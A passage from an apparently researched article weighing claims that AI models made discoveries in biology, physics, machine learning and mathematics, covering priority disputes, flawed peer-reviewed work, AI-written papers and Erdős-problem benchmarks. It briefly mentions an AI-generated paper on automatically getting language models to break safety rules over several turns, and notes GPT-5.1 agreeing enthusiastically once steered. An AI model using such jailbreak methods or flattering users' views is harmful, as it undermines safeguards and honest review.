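Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, covers his claim. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's team used.

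Mestre had also worked with Claude constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about these enzymes. He told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", but that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and wasn't claiming that it had. He said information about his group's work might have reached the model through training, but he considered it more plausible that people at Anthropic had supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

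Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. The company had acknowledged from the start that the enzyme itself was known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports the company's narrower claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene as part of a larger system. Anthropic did not respond when CNN asked for comment for its report of 8 October.

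Mestre says that his group knew about the system first, and Anthropic says that nobody had published it. Both claims can be true. If they are, Anthropic added to public knowledge on 23 September, but Claude was not the first to recognise the system. The same would have been true of co-scientist if Google had published its list of hypotheses before Penadés published his results.

Coincidence is also quite possible. The DNA is in shared databases, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The shared use of the 2022 data could be a coincidence too, though it looks suspicious at first. Anyone who noticed these repeats would want to know whether they produce RNA and would look for an existing experiment on a phage that has them, and there may be few such experiments.

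Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence about the model's contribution than most developers do. Their session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model (Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable at the time of the work) that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it unlikely that the agent was reciting someone's draft. But training could still have had a smaller influence that this evidence might not reveal, such as a tendency to look more closely at this enzyme than at the thousands of others.

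Anthropic could do more to settle the question by letting an outsider search the training data for text from Mestre's drafts and by publishing the instructions its scientists gave the agents. It could also repeat the agents' search with a model that finished training before Mestre uploaded the relevant drafts. If that model also found ART, the drafts would not be needed to explain the result. A failure would prove little, because an older model might just be worse at the task.

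Leakage is hard to detect in biology because much knowledge circulates for years in drafts, theses and conversations before it is published. Penadés and Mestre each wondered whether a company had seen their unpublished work, and each had to rely on that company for an answer. Mathematicians made a similar complaint about private drafts after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Mestre has since stopped using Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. The problem may grow as the tools become more useful, because once most of a field discusses its drafts with the same few models, developers will struggle to convince anyone that a model made a discovery alone.

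### Months for each hypothesis

Laboratories could not test hypotheses as fast as a model produces them, even if nobody doubted where the hypotheses came from. In a year, a system that returned five hypotheses every two days would produce about 900, but a laboratory with five researchers who each took three months per hypothesis could test only 20.

The most important questions will probably take longer than three months to answer. To learn what ART does, researchers have to show that the enzyme works and find out what it does with the RNA and what happens to the phage without it. For ripasudil, Ghareeb and colleagues say that even a proper comparison with Y-27632 would need other doses and longer treatment. Tests in animals and patients would come after that. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good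 student does almost by instinct. Agents can therefore speed up the reading and analysis, but not the experiments and trials that take most of the time.

The wait matters more because not every laboratory reports how its tests turned out. Suppose twenty laboratories each test a useless drug that a model has suggested, using a statistical test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. On average, one of them will see an effect and have a result to publish, while the others will have little reason to write up theirs. If only the positive result is published, readers will see one success for the model and no failures.

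A laboratory could avoid much of this by depositing a dated copy of the prompt and the model's full ranked list of hypotheses before it begins any experiments. It would then test some low-ranked hypotheses alongside the top ones and report all the results. The dated copy would show what the model was given and how many guesses it made, and the tests would show whether the hypotheses it ranked higher were more likely to be correct. The drawback is that researchers would spend months of laboratory time on ideas that the model had ranked low and that they also expected to fail.

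## Papers led by a language model

Several claims that a model has led research are based on how journal or conference reviewers judged a finished paper. Peer review gives a verdict sooner than a biology experiment, which may take months to show whether a model's hypothesis is right.

### An idea from GPT-5

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, tests new models by asking them about papers he knows well. In 2025 he asked GPT-5 about an article on quantum mechanics he co-wrote in 2014. According to Hsu's *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the model summarised the article perfectly and proposed a new way to study the same problem. He developed the proposal into *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), which Physics Letters B published after peer review. Hsu thinks it is the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came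 from an AI.

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system contains everything anyone can know about it, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes. The standard theory is linear, meaning that the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg tried out nonlinear versions, in which it does. Hsu asked whether such versions can agree with relativity.

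Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into moments, and a theory has to give consistent answers for all of them. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger wrote quantum field theory in a form that permits any slicing, even an uneven one. Suppose the slice moves forward slightly at a point x, and then at a point y so distant that light could not get from one to the other in time. Moving it at y first and x second must lead to the same state. In the standard theory this requires

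[H(x), H(y)] = 0

where H(x) is the Hamiltonian density at x and [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero if the order of A and B makes no difference. GPT-5 suggested applying the same requirement to nonlinear theories. With an extra, state-dependent term N, it becomes

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

Here ħ is a constant, and δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x from moving the slice at y. This second part appears because moving the slice changes the state, and N depends on the state.

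Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear theories. Two failed, including one that Kaplan and Rajendran designed in 2021 to prevent any influence from travelling faster than light. The third, a theory of Weinberg's type, passes provided that operators at distant points still commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this property and that Weinberg's theory therefore fails too.

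To check the work, Hsu had one instance of a model generate each step and separate instances verify it, using GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri explains in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the models go back and forth for a few rounds, and if they agree, the idea is probably good. Kajuri also points out that Hsu had given GPT-5 a large hint by telling it to consider the state of the whole field. He thinks the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach was not a big stretch from there. But deriving a condition on nonlinear theories from it seemed clever to him, and he would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had thought of it.

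### Two accounts of the same work

The physics article mentions none of this. In the preprint's acknowledgements, Hsu wrote that he had used the three models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", and that he had checked everything and took full responsibility for it.

He gave a fuller account in a companion paper, where he wrote that the main idea had originated with GPT-5 and that he had used the models extensively to perform calculations, find errors and generate the finished article. He had meant to post the companion in the AI section of the preprint site arXiv, but received a message that it was not appropriate there. He instead shared it as a file, linked in the notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of his podcast Manifold. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* noticed that the two papers gave different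 accounts and thought this might break the journal's rules.

Hsu was still far more open about GPT-5's role than he had to be. Without the companion paper, outsiders could not have credited the model with the idea, and critics would have seen another flawed physics article rather than a test of what a model can do.

### A test for the wrong property

The main objection came from Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that the condition detects whether the Hamiltonian is local, not whether the theory is nonlinear. A Hamiltonian is local if each part of it depends only on conditions at a single point.

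| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | passes | passes (Weinberg's type) |
| Nonlocal | fails | fails (Kaplan and Rajendran's type) |

The top right entry is the problem, because physicists have known since about 1990 that Weinberg's theory conflicts with relativity. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed this using entangled particles. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two particles whose spins are always opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term λ⟨Z⟩Z. Z is the spin of his particle, +1 for up and −1 for down, and ⟨Z⟩ is its average in the current state. Before anyone measures, the average is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term appears immediately, however far away he is. Gisin showed that people could use effects like this to send signals faster than light. GPT-5's condition can't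 detect these effects because it doesn't account for entanglement or measurement.

Hsu knew that Weinberg's theory satisfies the condition under the usual assumption that distant operators commute, and he cited Gisin and Polchinski. His case against the theory therefore depended on the claim that these operators would stop commuting. Kajuri found that Hsu's argument showed only that they might stop, and suspected that in a local theory they never do. In February 2026, the physicist Lajos Diósi published *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, in which he called the central claim of Hsu's article incorrect and gave a short proof that Weinberg's type of theory satisfies the condition. He thought Hsu's mistake was to evolve the state and the fields with the same transformation, when the standard method keeps the two separate.

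Diósi and Oppenheim agree that Hsu's condition doesn't rule the theory out, but they describe the physics slightly differently. Oppenheim counts faster-than-light signalling as a violation of relativity, while Diósi says the theory loses causality but still treats every slicing of spacetime alike.

Hsu replied to Oppenheim by pointing to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, which fails the new condition even though its designers believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. The condition may therefore be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Kajuri also thought this might be the article's most important result. Oppenheim thinks Gisin and Polchinski's argument already covers the theory.

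Kajuri raised a different problem. In 1994 Torre and Varadarajan showed that, with more than one dimension of space, evolving a quantum field between arbitrary slices generally doesn't work in the usual mathematical framework, even for the simplest field. GPT-5 had not connected this result with its proposal. Hsu answered that the 1994 result concerns the accumulated change between distant slices, whereas his condition concerns tiny local changes. If he is right, the article may still contribute a new way to exclude some nonlocal theories, though that is a much smaller result than the one in its abstract.

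### Experts and models missed it

Oppenheim did not see the main flaw at first either. In the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on his blog superposer, he wrote that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics and complained that the article was unnecessary. He updated the post after a closer look revealed the deeper error. Since a specialist who was already suspicious needed a second reading, it is not surprising that the journal's referees let the article through. Hsu has compared a model to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

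Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the article. None of them found the error until he pointed them towards it, and then GPT-5.1 agreed with him enthusiastically. This weakens the case for having models check each other, which provides an independent check only if they make different mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may often make the same ones. A verifier in Hsu's procedure could confirm that each equation followed from the last without checking whether the condition tested the right thing.

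Two later projects in physics seem to have gone better. Harvard Gazette (2026) reported in February on Andrew Strominger and colleagues' work on gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Strominger had stalled on a conjecture about a type of gluon interaction that physicists sometimes presumed could not occur. The team made progress with GPT-5.2 Pro and an in-house OpenAI model that could work on a problem for 12 hours at a time. OpenAI quoted a physicist who called the preprint "clearly journal-level research", though the company presumably chose which quotations to publish. The preprint is a stronger candidate than Hsu's article for a useful paper with a large contribution from a model, but experts on the problem were working with the models.

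In a guest post for Anthropic, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation without touching a file himself. They went through more than 110 drafts and had a paper in two weeks, when he would normally expect to need a year. He considers the paper rigorous and important, but Claude's work was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy. He concluded that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet".

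### Sakana's AI Scientist

Other developers have tried to do without the expert. In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced the AI Scientist, which ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them, but people still had to write a code template for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that doesn't need templates.

The system starts from a broad topic, proposes ideas and searches the literature for similar work. It then runs experiments in four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it writes several programs in parallel, tries to fix those that crash and improve those that run, and has an LLM pick the best one to carry forward. It repeats the best experiments with different random seeds to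 measure how much the results vary. An LLM then writes the paper, and a model that can read images checks the figures.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether such papers belong in the scientific record.

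People chose which papers to submit but didn't edit them. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team selected three. The system ran each of these several times, and the team submitted the best paper from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready. They say they wanted to find out whether the system could get one paper through review, and that they didn't measure how often it would succeed.

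The successful paper reported that a penalty added to a neural network's training, meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, didn't help. This suited the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which specialised in negative results. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the system's code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can get repeated examples right by memorising them, so the overlap could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap. One of those two reviewers recommended acceptance but admitted to having quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

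Yamada and colleagues note that workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions, against 20–30% at the main conferences. If each of the system's three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. Even at 35% each, at least one would get in about 73% of the time. They judged that none of the three was good enough for a main conference.

Zochi, a later system from the company Intology, produced a paper that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted for its main proceedings in 2025. The paper described an automatic way to get LLMs to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, and the paper lists two human authors. ACL's main proceedings are much more selective than the venue where Sakana succeeded, but the acceptance doesn't show how many attempts Intology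 made.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replaced anonymous reviewers with people who had already spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the answers weren't online for an agent to look up. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed its work.

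The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for running experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

One question was whether people can measure and control an LLM's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, without anyone noticing, because the right answers aren't available yet. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

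The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected the papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6.

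David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, found the choices in the personality paper bizarre. The agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", for no clear reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. By the paper's own account, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method when the comparison was fair. Africa did find it new and surprising that a model could take on the style of a misbehaving AI without giving harmful answers.

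The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found none useful and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, called this "proof by example". He agreed from his own experience that those signals fail, but a few failures can't show that every other signal would fail too. The agent instead offered a simpler alarm, which Nguyen thought largely copied earlier work. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

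According to the logs, the agents ended up with such weak papers because they began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had 110 hours left. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

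They also had plenty of warning. Their self-review was done by a second agent that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, perhaps partly because the self-review listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts. The self-review's steady rejections don't prove that it judges papers well, because it might have rejected good ones too.

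Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first setup had held the agents back. This agent improved on the earlier ones by finding and using real data that had changed over time. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Kirgis and colleagues judged that it too had made no new contribution.

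Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Several of the people who designed the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The instructions required a paper, which could have pushed an agent with no good result into writing up a bad one. Stronger models may already do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. However, the reviewers' specific complaints are hard to attribute to bias, particularly their objection to concluding from a few failed signals that all possible signals would fail.

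### What acceptance shows

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Reviewers may have only a few hours for a paper and seldom rerun the experiments. They mostly judge whether the work looks plausible and suits the venue.

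This has worked fairly well for human authors, partly because a plausible paper is hard to write. Someone who can handle the Tomonaga–Schwinger equations has usually spent years learning the subject and has probably heard of Gisin and Polchinski. A model can produce the same equations in minutes, so they are weaker evidence that anyone has understood the problem. Oppenheim calls the result "science slop", work that has the form of scholarship without the substance.

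A paper takes a person months, but a developer can generate many cheaply and choose which to submit, which weakens the evidence further. An acceptance shows only that a system can produce at least one paper that satisfies a few reviewers. Reviewers usually don't make the checks needed to tell whether a paper is right or useful, such as inspecting the code, which is how Yamada and colleagues found the overlap in their own system's data.

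Reviewers who use LLMs may not do much better, judging by how three leading models handled Hsu's article. Africa's and Nguyen's reviews were far more informative than a conference decision, but each required a specialist who had already worked on the question for months, and most papers will never have such a reviewer.

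## Erdős problems and other listed open questions in mathematics

Mathematicians keep public lists of unsolved problems. A solution to a listed problem is easier to judge than a paper on a topic a language model chose, because someone thought the problem worth posing before any model solved it. AI developers have used the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996) more than any others. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems and offered cash prizes for some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

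Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, so someone may have solved it decades ago in a paper he has never seen.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that they had used GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that this was a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. Weil deleted the post.

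The solutions were correct but not new, and "listed as open" had become "unsolved" by the time the claim reached the vice president. The embarrassment drew attention away from how useful it was to find them. Someone who can't find an existing solution may spend months looking for another. Keyword searches often miss old papers, which may use different terms or settle a question in passing without mentioning Erdős. An LLM can recognise that a theorem answers the question even when it is written in unfamiliar language. Marking these problems as solved also makes the list a better test of later models, because any solved problem still listed as open can lead to another false claim of discovery.

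A proof in Lean can still leave some doubt about whether a problem is solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that were available in Lean at the time, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four problems among these as unambiguously solved by the agent. Some of the other statements were variants or parts of a problem. In one case, the word "density" could mean three things. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and the third is still open.

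### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, was much harder to dismiss as neglected. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. But a point can have 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each of these sums gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into unit distances, so a large grid has nearly 8n pairs.

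Erdős chose distances with more and more such sums as the grid grew, and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases. He conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also approaches 1. The strongest proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many n. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

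1. Treat the grid as the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The number 5 then factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1. More factors give more numbers of length 1, and so more unit distances.
2. Replace the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, called number fields. In a suitable field of high degree, a single ordinary prime splits into many factors.
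3. Keep the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee an endless tower of fields in which the quantities that work against the construction stay under control.
4. View each field as a lattice in a space of many dimensions, cut out a bounded piece and project it onto the plane.

If f measures the degree, the resulting set has at most A^f points and, up to a factor of two, at least B^f unit distances, where B is larger than A. The exponent therefore stays near log B / log A, which is above 1, even as f grows. For example, if A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02.

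The model's proof gave no value for δ. In the simplified version, δ is about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then refined the argument to show that δ can be 0.014, as OpenAI (2026) reported in its announcement. Even at that value, n has to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^21 for n^0.014 to double, so the result matters for the theory but not for any set of points someone might draw.

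Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unlike with the October claim, OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, including Bloom, before announcing it, and nine of them published the simplified version with their comments. A later project wrote the result in Lean. The original proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The conjecture is therefore false beyond reasonable doubt, though nobody knows where between 1.014 and 4/3 the best exponent lies.

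Bloom thinks people missed it because a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help and know the relevant theory. Even then, the natural first attempt is to choose one larger field and add more points, which Sawin showed just reproduces Erdős's old bound. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he called that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

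This is the best example so far of an innovation overhang. Number theorists had most of the tools for this geometry problem, but few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. She also complained that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. A human author might not have known about that work, but this excuse is less convincing for a model trained on the literature.

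### A polynomial map with no way back

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to compute a new point from a given one. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed locally, meaning that two points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is never zero can also be reversed as a whole, by another polynomial map. The mathematician Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

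On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted this map from three dimensions to three:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The output therefore doesn't reveal which of the three was the input. Anyone can check this by hand; for the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

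A blind search would have been unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, by the formula in Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), and all of them must be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

Tao's post also explains why a counterexample exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split back into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which means three inputs have the same output. But as long as the linear and quadratic parts share no root, a small change can't mix up the roots of one with those of the other, so the multiplication map can still be reversed locally. The hard part is finding a three-dimensional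 slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Such a slice exists, but Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this "miracle".

The correctness of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is not in doubt. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said someone had checked it in Lean, a proof-checking system, before he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it independently in Isabelle, another such system.

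There is much less evidence about who did what. Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, for asking about the conjecture, and "my other close friend fable", Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for working on it during the World Cup final. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the prompt included encouragement similar to what Claude received in a later project on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In that project, a colleague without mathematical training mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Encouragement contains no mathematics, but the footnote doesn't show what else Alpöge, an expert, put in the prompt.

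van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the map. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and tried to find a route that didn't need AI. He started from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z, which equals x(1 + xy + x²z). No component of a reversible polynomial map can factor like this, so any map that contains this polynomial and has a constant, nonzero determinant must be a counterexample. He then made the simplest available choice at each step and arrived at essentially the same map as Alpöge, using only elementary algebra.

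Mathematicians could in principle have done this decades ago. But van den Essen already had the answer, and he got the idea of starting with a polynomial that factors from a former student's remark about Alpöge's map. Just knowing that a counterexample existed was a large hint, much like the known set size that helped AlphaEvolve.

The conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension from three up. It is easy to prove in one dimension, and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) described the two-dimensional case as still open in November. Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples within a day of the result, and three days later Speyer explained them geometrically. Gao extended the construction in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), with Claude Fable 5 assisting in the proofs.

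### A group that permutations can't imitate

OpenAI announced ten more results around the beginning of August, from an internal version of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The most discussed result was about groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be carried out one after another, such as the rotations of a cube. Some groups are infinite, and mathematicians want to know whether finite objects can approximate them.

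A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it. More precisely, for any finite set of the group's elements and any small error ε, there must be some number n for which each element in the set can be assigned a permutation of n points (a way of rearranging them) under two conditions. Applying the permutations for g and h in turn must match the permutation for their product, except on a fraction ε of the points. The permutations for any two different elements must also disagree on all but a fraction ε of the points. Mathematicians had proved several conjectures for all sofic groups, but for more than 25 years nobody knew whether a non-sofic group existed.

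The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that one of the ten proofs shows that a non-sofic group exists. METR counts this as half of Problem 100 on the mathematician Ben Green's list. The other half, which remains open, is the same question about hyperlinear groups, which are defined with matrices instead of the permutations used for sofic groups. METR noted in August that Green had not yet marked the problem as solved.

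OpenAI briefly described the human role in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It said that people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and that the model then wrote each one in Lean. It put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, which its wording suggests is the total for all ten.

SiliconANGLE pointed out on 2 August that none of the ten proofs had been peer reviewed, and that someone still had to confirm that the Lean statements matched the original questions. For the non-sofic group, checking the statement should be much quicker than reading the proof, because the definition takes only a few lines. The result is therefore probably correct, but at that point experts had scrutinized it much less than they had the unit distance result when OpenAI announced it.

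### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems their models tried and failed to solve before these announcements. Tao complained about this, and about undisclosed costs and human guidance, in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom responded with a test in which the number of problems attempted is known.

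Bloom picked the open Erdős problems he considered most difficult and interesting. The test divides them into 68 conjectures, and the model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, which ends once it has spent $300 or run for 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The checking program accepts only a proof of the exact statement, so a model can't succeed by changing the statement.

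A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none. Astra's effective budget was larger than the others' because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices and the software applied the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

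They also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, the largest number can be below any fixed fraction of 2^n (disproof) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network that is close enough to two-colourable never needs more than three colours (disproof) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
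| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers involve many different primes (proof) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size (proof) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate in a certain type of network problem (proof) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Much of the extra money was spent on problems that Astra never solved. It made 172 complete attempts at 56 of them. If each attempt had had even a one in ten chance of success, about 17 would have succeeded, so Astra could not solve most of these problems at these budgets. It solved Problems 74 and 126 on every attempt.

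The score probably understates Astra's ability in mathematics, because it had to write every proof in Lean within the budget. Under these rules, a model that found the unit distance proof might still have failed because it could not produce the 1.2 million lines of Lean. Bloom also admits that the choice of problems reflects his taste, and seven of them are about one topic, Sidon sets.

The test was out of date within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, the month after the company's announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations. The 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost, so this share, a quarter, can't be compared with Astra's 3% success rate. But it does show that some problems an AI system could not solve for a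 few hundred dollars in August had been solved by late October.

### Obscure problems and famous ones

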